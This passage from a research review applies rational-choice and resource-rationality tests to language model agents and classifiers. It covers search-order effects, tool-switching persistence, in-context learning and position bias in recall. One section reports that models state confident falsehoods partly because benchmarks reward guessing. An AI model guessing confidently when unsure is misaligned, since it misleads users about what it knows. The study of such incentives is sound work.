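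### Which document comes first

Besides their dead-end experiment, Xiao and Yu tested whether the order of search results changes an agent's answer. One question asks who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. In this fictional world, three documents name Ines Ashdown (the correct answer), two name Maren Morrow, and fifteen are unrelated. The agent's first search returns one document for each candidate and one unrelated document. Xiao and Yu changed only which candidate's document came first. The agent had three tool calls, so after that search it could open two documents or search again. In a comparison condition, it had no tools, but the prompt contained all five relevant documents in full.

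During search, putting the wrong document first raised adoption of the wrong answer by 45.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 26 points for Opus 5. When the prompt contained all the evidence, document order made no difference to either model. Seven of the other eight models also showed a clear order effect during search, but only Qwen3-Next showed one when the prompt contained all the evidence.

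We would expect this if the agents lacked information while searching. Xiao and Yu also recorded which documents each agent opened. The table shows how often the agent adopted the wrong answer in runs where the wrong document came first.

| Model | Opened a document naming the correct answer | Opened no such document |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0% of 58 runs | 43% of 142 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% of 193 runs | 29% of 7 runs |

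Opus 5 went wrong only when it hadn't opened a document that supported the correct answer, which fits well with missing information as the cause. An earlier version of the experiment also supports this explanation. It checked the three-call limit only once per turn, so an agent could exceed the limit by sending several calls together, and Opus 5's order effect was 7 points. When Xiao and Yu checked the limit on every call, the effect rose to 36 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's effect changed little, from 23 to 28 points. These early versions were less well controlled because they inserted a document at the top of the page instead of swapping two. In the stricter version, this often changed the page's contents as well as its order.

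GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers may have been reasonable given what it had read, even though it had nearly always opened a document naming the correct answer. That answer was better supported only because three documents named it and two named the other candidate, and an agent that had opened one of each couldn't know this. The documents' wording was little help either. When Xiao and Yu gave Haiku 4.5 pairs of opposing texts and asked which belonged to an unnamed class, it was right 59% of the time, not far above chance.

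The reported rates suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol treated the two documents as equally convincing and broke the tie by favoring the first. It gave the first-listed document's answer in about 68% of runs when that answer was wrong and about 70% when it was right (assuming that all its wrong answers named the planted candidate). Tie-breaking would also explain why the effect disappeared when the model could see all five documents.

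Breaking a tie this way does no harm if the agent reports that it is guessing. The prompt asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, so a figure near 50 would be reasonable and 95 would be an error. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have used its calls better. With the wrong document first, Opus 5 answered correctly in about 65% of runs, although it opened a supporting document in only 29%. It may have used its calls for more searches, which return short extracts that often contain the answer.

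Several features of the experiment make these interpretations less certain. The two main conditions differ in more than cost, because the full-evidence prompt contained whole documents instead of extracts, and Xiao and Yu shuffled the documents after the first separately for each order. They describe the full-evidence condition as a reference point, not a matched test. The agents also chose which documents to open, so the runs in which Opus 5 opened a correct one may have differed in other ways. Finally, an agent may have read the answer in a document's extract without opening the document.

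The measure of adoption also overcounts, because it includes any answer that the grader marked wrong and that contains the wrong candidate's full name, even if the agent only mentioned that candidate. Of 155 responses inspected, 20 were false positives of this kind. Excluding them lowers Opus 5's order effect from 26 to 23 points and the 43% in the table to 37%. None of the false positives came from a run in which the agent had opened a correct document, so the contrast between the two models remains.

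A cleaner test would put just two documents in the prompt, one for each candidate, and vary their order. If GPT-5.6 Sol still favoured whichever candidate came first, having to open documents couldn't be the reason. The experimenter could then add the other three documents and see whether the preference disappeared.

### Checking a wrong suggestion

In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. This time the documents differed in quality. Firsthand records from the period supported the correct answer, and later records supported the wrong one. Each agent had eight tool calls. The suggestion lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points but had no detectable effect on Opus 5's.

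GPT-5.6 Sol mostly failed to find the evidence. Its searches returned a document that contradicted the user's suggestion in 34.5% of runs, compared with 75.5% when the user made no suggestion. In the 66 runs where it opened such a document, it never adopted the wrong answer. This supports the idea that it was breaking ties in the order experiment, because it judged well when the documents gave it a reason to prefer one answer.

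So GPT-5.6 Sol lacked information, but not because of its budget. When Xiao and Yu told it to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis, its accuracy rose by 40 points with the same eight calls. The model could have run a better program on the same machine, so by Russell and Subramanian's standard, its usual way of searching fell short of the constrained optimum on these questions.

GPT-5.6 Sol might do less badly where users are usually right. GPT-5.6 Luna, a related model, lost 43.5 points of accuracy after a wrong suggestion and gained 30.5 after a correct one. If *p* is the share of users who are right, suggestions raise Luna's accuracy on average when 30.5*p* > 43.5(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 59%. The search tool also matched keywords, so an agent that takes "can you check?" to mean "look this person up" will mostly find documents that mention that person. The suggested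 name appeared in 68% of Sol's queries, up from 15%.

More information doesn't help every model. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 45% of the runs where it had opened contrary evidence. When instructed to look for such evidence, it opened more of it, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. A bigger search budget would probably change little, so its developer would need to work on how the model weighs documents.

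### Choices that no cost of information explains

Each of these experiments tests one limit. Economists have also asked whether any limit on information at all could explain a set of choices. This helps with the problem of invented costs, because the costs don't need to be known. The tests require known payoffs and a record of how often each action *a* coincided with each state of the world ω, written *P*(*a*, ω).

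Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, set out three such conditions. One comes from work by Caplin and Martin in 2015 and has the name "no improving action switches". For every action *a* that the chooser takes and every alternative *b*, it requires

$$\sum_{\omega} P(a,\omega)\,u(a,\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega} P(a,\omega)\,u(b,\omega)$$

where *u* is the payoff. In words, the chooser shouldn't be able to gain by replacing one action with another everywhere it occurs.

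Suppose a system treats 60 patients, of whom 40 are ill. Treating someone who is ill is worth +1, treating someone who is well is worth −3, and leaving anyone untreated is worth 0. The treatments are worth 40 − 60 = −20 in total, or an average of −0.33 each. Treating nobody would have been better, and the system could have done that without learning more about any patient, so a lack of information does not excuse its decisions. At these payoffs, treatment makes sense only when the chance of illness is above 75%, and the system treated people whose average chance was 67%.

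A system doesn't fail the test merely because it lacks information. Suppose 50 of the 60 treated patients had been ill, so that each treatment was worth +0.33 on average, and the system had left 40 other patients untreated, 20 of them ill. Treating all 40 would have been worth 20 − 60 = −40, so the system was right not to treat them, given that it couldn't tell which were ill.

The condition assumes that the chooser knows how common the illness is and how reliable its evidence is. A system that overestimates the reliability of its diagnostic test could fail the condition by acting sensibly on a false belief. The condition also assumes that the payoffs are the ones the chooser was pursuing. If the developers rewarded every correct treatment and ignored unnecessary ones, treating all 60 was the best choice under the training objective, even though it was wrong for the patients.

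A chooser can pass this test and still gather information badly. The second condition, "no improving attention cycles", comes from Caplin and Dean (2015) and compares tasks with different payoffs. In one experiment by Dean and Neligh, people saw 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct guess earned a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning a fixed cash prize, depending on the round. People were right about 67% of the time when the chance was 5% and 71% when it was 40%.

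Now imagine swapping the two levels of accuracy. The 5-point task would gain 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 points, and the 40-point task would lose 0.04 × 40 = 1.6. The swap makes people worse off overall, so their choices are consistent with attention being costly and people spending more of it where it paid more. For two tasks of this simple kind, with rewards *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> and accuracies *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub>, the condition reduces to

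$$(r_2 - r_1)(q_2 - q_1) \ge 0$$

If people had been more accurate for the smaller reward, no fixed cost of attention could explain their choices. In general, the condition requires that, for any chain of tasks, using the information learned in each task to choose the best actions in the next never raises the total payoff.

The third condition, "no improving switches", is stricter. It applies to a chooser with a fixed capacity, who can use any method of learning within that limit without extra effort. Such a chooser should never be able to do better in one task by using what they learned in another. People in the 5-point task could have gained 0.2 points this way, which violates the condition. They could evidently reach 71% accuracy, and would have done so in both tasks if it had taken no extra effort. With a fixed capacity, accuracy in an experiment like this should be the same at every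 reward.

Caplin and colleagues applied the tests to several existing experiments. They rejected fixed capacity when people judged the colours of balls, counted them, or picked the most frequent shape. They couldn't reject it when people judged the size of an angle, perhaps because trying harder doesn't help much there. Choices in the shape experiment also violated the second condition slightly, so even a model with a cost of attention doesn't fit them exactly.

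An experimenter could vary the points a language model agent is offered for a correct answer, and record each choice and the correct answer. But points in a prompt are only text, and a model whose training never rewarded saving effort may ignore them. An agent that ignores the points and is equally accurate at every level passes both conditions in this simple case. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence that a choice is optimal, though the tests can still show that the effort of getting and processing information doesn't explain it.

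### Classifiers that learn less than they could

The payoffs of a machine-learning classifier determine how its parameters change in training, so they are more than text. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) used this to apply the tests to CheXNeXt, a neural network that looks for disease in chest X-rays. They trained it 400 times with each of three weights on pneumonia, which was labeled in only 1.3% of the images. A higher weight penalizes a missed case more heavily relative to a false alarm.

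The network passed the test of choosing well given what it had learned. With a heavy weight on pneumonia, its output probabilities were inflated, as its training objective required. But it failed the test for fixed capacity. A network trained with a heavy weight would have done better on its own training objective if it had learned what the same network learned with a lighter weight. It evidently could have, since the architecture and the images were the same.

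The results were still consistent with costly learning. The network behaved as if the better way of learning had a cost that was justified only under some weights. Caplin and colleagues call this a pseudo-cost and say that it needn't correspond to any real resource, such as time or electricity. A developer who treated it as a fixed constraint might therefore excuse the network's performance as the best it could achieve, when a different way of training would have improved it.

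Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested one such change. Suppose doctors consider a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The obvious approach is to train the network with those weights. The alternative is to train it with equal weights, so that it estimates the probability *q* of pneumonia as well as it can, and adjust its predictions afterwards. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the adjusted prediction is

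$$p = \frac{99q}{99q + 1 - q}$$

The alternative did better by the doctors' own measure, at every stage of training and in every run. Autor and colleagues found the same result with a different kind of network that sorted everyday images.

They explain this by separating two tasks that the training objective rewards together: learning to tell cases apart and choosing what to report about them. The unequal weights give the right incentive for choosing what to report. But under the formula, a patient with a 20% chance of pneumonia gets a prediction of 96%, and one with a 60% chance gets 99%. These reports are so close that the network gains little by learning to distinguish the patients. It gains more with equal weights, and the adjustment can then be made without further training.

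The predictions of the network trained on the doctors' weights carried less information, because they distinguished patients less well. This loss came from the incentive, not from the X-rays or the size of the network. Autor and colleagues show this in two applications, but note that weighted training has improved results on other benchmarks, so the effect has to be checked case by case.

### Longer reasoning on harder puzzles

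Trained image classifiers use the same amount of computation on every image. A language model that reasons in writing can use more on hard problems, and if it does so in proportion to the value of the extra reasoning, its behavior fits the formula for resource rationality. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, looked for this behavior in DeepSeek R1 and V3 and two versions of Qwen3-Next.

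Each puzzle had between 3 and 16 variables, all either 0 or 1, and a list of trials with their outcomes. Two of the variables determined the outcome by a logical rule, such as AND (both must be 1) or XOR (exactly one must be 1), and the model had to find the pair. It could test one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs each one ruled out. The number of possible pairs rises from 3 with 3 variables to 120 with 16.

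The models wrote more as the number of variables and trials grew, and switched from testing pairs to elimination as the number of pairs grew. DeepSeek R1 was nearly always right. DeepSeek V3 did worse on XOR puzzles with many variables, and its accuracy fell sharply when it had to answer without reasoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality can emerge without any reward for saving computation.

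The increase in length is weak evidence for this. A simple program that checked every pair in turn would also write more on larger puzzles, without comparing costs with benefits. Hu and colleagues themselves note that models may write longer answers because they have trouble keeping track of intermediate results, rather than because they allocate effort deliberately.

The change of strategy is more interesting, but the evidence for it is noisy. The number of pairs and trials explained a modest part of the variation. Another language model classified the strategies and agreed with human labels on 86% of a sample. The models used elimination less on XOR puzzles, and Hu and colleagues argue this was efficient because a single XOR trial rules out fewer pairs.

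That argument doesn't hold on average. Suppose there are 16 variables, 8 of which are 1 on a given trial, and every pair is equally likely to be the right one. If the rule is AND, a positive outcome leaves 28 of the 120 pairs and a negative one leaves 92, for an average of 77 when weighted by how often each occurs. If the rule is XOR, a positive outcome leaves 64 pairs and a negative one leaves 56, for an average of 60, so XOR trials rule out more pairs. But they are harder to use, because an XOR trial never eliminates a single variable and the model has to keep a list of pairs, whereas a positive AND trial eliminates every variable that was 0. This extra record-keeping could still make it sensible to avoid elimination.

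The study didn't vary the charge for reasoning. A direct test would give a model the same puzzle several times with different charges per thousand tokens and different rewards for a correct answer. Suppose another thousand tokens would raise its accuracy from 90% to 92%. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the extra tokens are worth using at a charge of 0.01 points but not at 0.05. If it earns 10 points, they are worth using at either charge. A model that wrote the same amount in all four cases would be responding to the puzzle's difficulty and ignoring the charge.

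### Tools that stop working without notice

An agent can also be slow to change course when new information takes no extra effort to get. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents scheduling tasks and three groups of tools that appeared to do the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others returned a failure message. Over 90 turns, the working group changed without announcement after turns 15, 40 and 65. After turns 40 and 65, Ye copied the saved session and continued it in three versions, where the working group changed to one that had worked before, changed to one that had never worked, or stayed the same.

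The table shows the share of turns on which the agent completed the task after turn 40. The last column is explained below it.

| Model | No change | Change to a group that had worked before | Change to a group that had never worked | Focus score, usual prompt and added policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 0.14, 0.86 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 0.38, 0.74 |
| mimo-v2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 0.13, 0.15 |
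| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 0.25, 0.32 |

Ye's main score multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that called all three groups on every turn would have a share of one third each time and score 0.11 after two changes, although it would complete every task. gpt-5.5 did roughly this. It usually called the working group along with others, so a low score doesn't mean that it was stuck. Calls carried no penalty, and an agent that knows its tools can fail without warning has a good reason to hedge. Penalizing each call would show whether gpt-5.5 hedges because extra calls carry no penalty.

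The failures of gemini-3.5-flash-lite are harder to explain as a response to constraints. When the working group changed to one that had never worked before, the model didn't call it at all on 57% of turns, compared with 19% when nothing changed. Missing information is unlikely to be the reason, because every bad call returned a failure message, trying another group carried no penalty, and the whole session still fitted in the model's context. That doesn't necessarily make the behaviour a sunk-cost effect. Ye points out that an agent that misses the working group may never have settled on the previous one. For deepseek-v4-pro, success depended mostly on which group it happened to settle on early in the session.

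Ye then added an instruction to the prompt to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. This policy gave no information about which group was working. Even so, gpt-5.5 and deepseek-v4-pro improved greatly and no longer failed to find the working group when it changed to one that had never worked before. Both models could evidently follow a more focused policy with the same information. The other two hardly changed. They may have been unable to follow the policy over a long session, which would be a computational limit, or they may have disregarded it. Asking them at each turn which tool had last succeeded would help distinguish these explanations.

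Switching after a single failure is the right policy only because these tools either always worked or never did. Suppose instead that a working tool fails on 30% of calls and that, before any failure, there is a 4% chance the tool is permanently broken. One failure raises that chance to only 12%, and three in a row raise it to 61%, so an agent should wait longer before switching. Ye suggests studying random failures next, which would be a good test of whether persistence depends on the value of the information. An agent that waits equally long with both kinds of tool is following a habit, even if that wait is right for one of them.

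## Deriving the behaviour from the training objective

An agent that waits equally long before abandoning a reliable tool and an unreliable one may have learned to do this in training. If we know what training rewarded and on what data, we can work out which policy would have scored best, predict where that policy will fail the user's task, and test the prediction on new cases. Testing on new cases is essential because almost any behaviour would be optimal under some imagined training. Without it, this method could be made to fit almost any result, which is the complaint Bowers and Davis made about Bayesian models of people.

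*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with the training objective because developers define it explicitly, while the behaviour it produces is hard to interpret. The paper follows the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Knowing the ideal solution helps even when a model only approximates it, because any departure from the ideal needs another explanation.

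For the search agent, the training data may matter as much as the reward. In the earlier example, the agent with the good search tool should have left after nine failures, given an 80% chance that its line held the answer. If the first promising lead had held the answer 98% of the time in training, the chance of success after ten failures would have been 17% instead of 3%, and the best policy would have been to stay until sixteen searches had failed. An agent that learned this policy would make seven searches too many on the user's documents.

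The lack of a penalty for searching would not produce this behaviour by itself, because the agent would still do best to search the most likely line of inquiry. The explanation therefore predicts that agents trained on questions with more dead ends will switch sooner, which a developer could check. Outsiders usually can't, because companies don't release the training data of many leading systems, as Ku and colleagues point out. Researchers have instead argued from what is publicly known about training, or trained small models themselves.

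### Guessing when unsure

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that models guess partly because tests reward guessing.

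Suppose a model's best answer has probability *c* of being right. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses *k* points, and "I don't know" scores 0. Answering is worth *c* − *k*(1 − *c*) on average, so it beats "I don't know" when

$$c > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If wrong answers lose nothing, any guess with a positive chance is worth making, even a random birthday with a chance of 1 in 365. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

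Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and would guess right on a quarter of the rest. With no penalty for wrong answers, the first model answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60, while the second guesses, gets 10 more right and scores 70. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the first model still scores 60, but the second has 30 wrong answers and scores −20.

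Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates answers on a scale, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains some false statements.

This survey shows what the benchmarks reward, which may differ from what training rewarded. Benchmarks influence training only if developers use similar scoring in reinforcement learning, or choose among versions of a model by their benchmark results. Both are plausible, but the survey doesn't measure either. Three of the paper's four authors, including Kalai, work at OpenAI, and their main proposal is that benchmark scoring should change. A developer could also penalize wrong answers in its own training even if the benchmarks stayed the same, although its models might then rank lower.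 The arithmetic is correct regardless, but the authors' affiliation is a reason to look carefully at how they divide responsibility between benchmarks and developers.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about scoring, using eight of the same benchmarks, so it adds little independent evidence. It also suggests that the programs that score answers during training may reward confident, fluent writing more than accuracy, which would encourage guessing even if no benchmark did.

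A better test is to change the reward and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) did this by giving models credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" earns *r*, answering earns more on average only when the probability of being right, *c*, is above *r*, so raising *r* should make the model abstain more. In its experiments, adjusting this credit directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate credit could significantly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

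This result also helps test the rival explanation that models guess because they can't tell what they don't know. A model that couldn't tell would abstain at random, so its right and wrong answers would fall by the same proportion. If wrong answers fell much more than right ones, the models must have had some usable sense of their own uncertainty, but the earlier reward gave them no incentive to act on it.

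### Why there are gaps to guess at

Rewards for guessing explain why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why its first stage of training leaves it producing false statements. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would do this even if every sentence in the training text were true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can know only the ones it has seen, and it has usually seen too few examples to be sure of them all. Under certain assumptions, they prove that with at least 99% probability

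$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *s* is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data, *w* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, *N* is the number of examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text. With a billion examples about birthdays, of which 20% state a fact that appears only once, the bound is about 19% minus δ. The bound depends on *s* because *s* estimates how much of the subject the training text leaves out. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing.

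Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because a model with a large δ could predict text better by rescaling its probabilities. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala had proved a similar result for a setting without prompts or "I don't know" answers. The title can mislead, because a model that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements, though it predicts text very badly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise says that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because models can abstain.

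For a model fresh from pretraining, some false statements can be part of the best policy for predicting text with limited data. For example, a model may be constrained by not knowing a person's birthday. If the user asks for the date only "if you know", stating one anyway is wrong for that task, even if guessing was best for the training objective.

Other users, such as a programmer who can test a fix in seconds, may want a guess even if it has only a 30% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty in the prompt. Evaluators can also use this as a test. When the threshold rises from 50% to 90%, a model that follows the instruction should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of them right. A model that answers just as many is not responding to the stated penalty, as we might expect if training never penalized wrong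 answers.

### Common answers and rare ones

An older study, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), derived its predictions from pretraining alone, in which a model learns to predict the next word of internet text. One prediction was that the model would do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer.

Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose the model is decoding a message in which each letter has been shifted along the alphabet, and that it does this imperfectly. Then

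$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{code}) \;\propto\; P(\text{code} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

If the correct sentence fits the code ten times better than another sentence, but the other is a hundred times more common in ordinary text, the model should favour the wrong one by ten to one. A model that decoded every letter perfectly would rule out the wrong sentence, however common it was. So this bias requires both a training objective that rewards knowing what is common and a limit on how well the model can do the task.

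McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. The table gives some of GPT-4's results, including a counting result that Ku and colleagues report from the same research.

| Task | What varied | Accuracy when it was common | Accuracy when it was rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | The correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The correct answer | 97% | 53% |
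| Count letters | The correct answer (30 or 29) | 97% | 17% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The version of the rules | 42% | 23% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | The text to encode | 21% | 11% |

The counting result is especially hard to explain by difficulty, because counting 29 letters should be slightly easier than counting 30. GPT-4 also correctly decoded a sentence whose letters had been shifted by 13 places, a common cipher online. When the same sentence was shifted by 12 places, GPT-4 wrongly decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

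Favouring common text is a sensible way to decode most messages, because people usually encode ordinary sentences, but it fails when a user has encoded an unusual string of words. McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models would make mistakes, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about everyday use. They also left out the later stages of training, which may strengthen or weaken the effect.

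Both models are now long out of date, and newer models can reason in writing before they answer. If the bias comes from imperfect processing, working through the letters one at a time should reduce it. Consistent with this, Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found one. Ku and colleagues similarly report that models' choices between gambles were almost completely rational when the models reasoned step by step but noisy when they didn't.

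Neither result compares common answers with rare ones. A researcher could do so by testing one current model on McCoy and colleagues' matched sentences, with reasoning on and off. If reasoning closed the gap in accuracy between common and rare answers, the mistakes would probably come from a shortage of computation. If the gap remained, the model would be favouring common text even when it could work out the right answer.

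### Memorizing tasks or learning a general rule

When researchers train a model themselves, they know the data exactly and can compute the best policy instead of describing it in general terms. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) does this to explain how models learn from examples in their context. In the simplest of its three settings, each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and the model predicts the next ball. The other two involve fitting lines to data and labelling items.

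A model could learn the contents of every training urn and use the balls it has seen to work out which urn they came from. Wurgaft and colleagues call this the memorizing predictor. The model could instead assume that an urn may contain any mixture and estimate the mixture from the balls alone. This is the generalizing predictor.

Suppose training used only two urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%. A new urn then produces 60 red balls and 40 blue ones. The memorizing predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 80% urn, so it gives the next ball an 80% chance of being red. The generalizing predictor adds one to each count and gives a chance of 61/102, or about 60%.

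The memorizing predictor almost always does better on the training urns, so a model that only minimized its training error should adopt it. But models trained on many urns generalized instead, and those trained on a moderate number often generalized at first and memorized later. To explain this, Wurgaft and colleagues added two constraints. Networks prefer simpler solutions, and extra training provides evidence at a diminishing rate. The log odds in favour of memorizing are then

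$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - C$$

where *N* is the amount of training, Δ*L* is how much better memorizing predicts the training data, and *C* is a penalty for its extra complexity. The model's prediction is an average of the two predictors, with a weight of 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−η</sup>) on memorizing.

With invented values of γ = 1, α = 0.5, Δ*L* = 0.1 and *C* = 10, the two predictors have equal weight after 10,000 training steps. The weight on memorizing is below 1% after 2,500 steps and above 99% after 22,500. Doubling the complexity penalty delays the crossover to 40,000 steps. Each extra urn makes memorizing more complex, so models trained on many urns keep generalizing for longer.

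Wurgaft and colleagues estimated the complexity of each predictor by compressing its code and data. They fitted only three numbers to the models' behaviour (α, γ and β, which sets how heavily complexity counts), then used them to predict behaviour in both the conditions used for fitting and those left out. On average across many variations of the experiment, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the line-fitting models' predictions and agreed with the labelling models 92% of the time. For the urns, the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.97.

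One of the formula's new predictions was that the time before a model switches to memorizing should rise more than proportionally with the number of urns. It did, although the last two switches observed did not occur at the predicted times. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this to the way they reduced the size of training updates over time.

This is a much stronger case than an explanation fitted to behaviour already seen. Its weak point is the complexity penalty, because β is partly fitted to the behaviour it is meant to explain and falls as the network gets larger. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they only assume a link between how long a program is and how hard it is to build into a network. They also chose settings that two predictors describe well.

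*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) offers a different account of why learning from context appears and then fades. On its task, models ended up with a hybrid strategy that combined the context with what they had stored in their parameters. The paper suggests that a strategy can appear temporarily because another strategy helps it develop. A formula that only compares two fully developed strategies leaves out this help, so even if it fits the data closely, it doesn't establish how the change happened.

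Whether generalizing is optimal depends on which constraints we state. It does worse than memorizing on the training objective alone, but it may be optimal once we include the preference for simplicity. For a user with a new urn, generalizing is the better policy. In the runs where models later switched to memorizing, more training improved their performance on the training objective but made them less useful to that user.

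### Recall from the middle of a long context

Language models often recall information from the beginning and end of a long context better than information from the middle. People show a similar U-shaped pattern when they recall lists of words. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, propose that models develop this pattern by adapting to the kinds of retrieval they must do in training.

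Researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In the free recall task, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. In the running span task, it had to repeat only the last *n* items, with *n* chosen at random from 1 to 7. If each *n* is equally likely, the last item is needed in every trial, the seventh from last in one trial out of seven, and the first 57 in none. The best policy for running span alone is therefore to concentrate on the end of the list, which is what the models did.

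When Salvatore and colleagues trained the models on free recall alone, all of them remembered nearly everything, usually starting from the beginning. After training on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. Llama still recalled almost everything, but started from either end. A third task, in which models completed a sequence of symbols, produced a similar pattern, though the dip in the middle was much smaller for Llama.

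Since the networks were the same each time, these differences must come from the training tasks. That supports the view that retrieval demands shape recall. Salvatore and colleagues also call the U-shape an optimal adaptation under the limits of the architecture, but their results don't establish this. They didn't calculate the best recall curve for these networks, so the theory and data match only qualitatively.

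There is also reason to doubt that the dip is optimal. The combined task still required the models to recall every item, so only perfect recall could earn the best possible score. The GPT-2 models had come close to perfect recall when trained on free recall alone, which shows that they could store 64 items. Doing both tasks may have exceeded their capacity, but training may also have stopped before they found a policy that could do both. If the dip disappeared when the same networks were trained for longer, that would suggest that incomplete training had caused it.

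The retrieval demands don't explain the advantage for the beginning of the list either, since free recall requires every item equally. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it partly to the fact that, in most language models, each token draws only on itself and earlier ones. A different kind of network that also processes the list in order favoured the beginning too, but T5, which reads in both directions, did not. Disrupting the layers that attended unusually strongly to the first token removed the GPT-2 models' U-shape in the combined task, though it also reduced their recall of the whole list.

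The architecture may produce a U-shape without any training. In a simple example, three tokens pass through two layers. In each layer, a token keeps half of its own content and replaces the other half with the unweighted average of its own content and that of all earlier tokens. After both layers, 32% of the last token's content comes from the first token, 24% from the second and 44% from itself. The first token contributes more than the second because it feeds into all the others, and the last contributes most because it keeps much of its own content.

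Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found this kind of U-shape in untrained versions of GPT-2 and Qwen2, and reports that standard training doesn't remove it. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, also derive a built-in bias toward certain positions, often with a U-shape. These results are compatible with those of Salvatore and colleagues if the architecture makes the middle harder to use and the training task determines how far a model overcomes this. On that reading, the architecture causes the dip in GPT-2 and training only partly corrected it, so calling the dip an adaptation overstates the role of training.

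Evidence from recent practical tests is mixed. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which tests how well models use long histories of a user, found that in every set-up models did worse on information from the middle of histories of around 400,000 tokens or more. Giving the models a larger memory didn't remove this dip. However, the histories had probably repeated the very old information, which may explain why models did better on it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed rules at five positions in a file and detected no U-shape in how well models followed them, though the study could have missed a small one. One possible reason is that following a standing rule doesn't depend on the same kind of retrieval as answering a particular question.

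None of these studies measured how often real training text requires a model to use information from each part of a long context. A developer could measure this and use it to predict the recall curve before testing the model. Until someone does, applying the findings from lists of nouns to commercial models is conjecture.

The search agent's ten failures are in the middle of its context, between the question and the latest result, where recall may be worst. But poor recall is unlikely to be the main reason for persistence in the smaller models that Zhang and colleagues tested, since those models kept searching even when shown a running count of useless results.

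## Tracing the behaviour to a stage of training or a part of the model

Deriving a behaviour from the training objective shows that training could have produced it. To find out whether it did, researchers can change one stage of training, or one part of a finished model, and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose developers run the test suggested earlier, and the search agent does switch sooner after retraining on questions with more dead ends. The old training data then probably caused its persistence. The developers now know what to change, but not whether the persistence was an error. They would trace it to the data whether it was the best policy for the original training questions or a poor one even for those.

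### Repeating and swapping the fine-tuning

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, traced 32 biases in OLMo-7B and T5-11B, two models with public training data. Each bias score measures how a model's answers differ between prompts that contain a possible cause of the bias and matched control prompts. Scores range from −1 to 1, and positive scores indicate the usual human bias.

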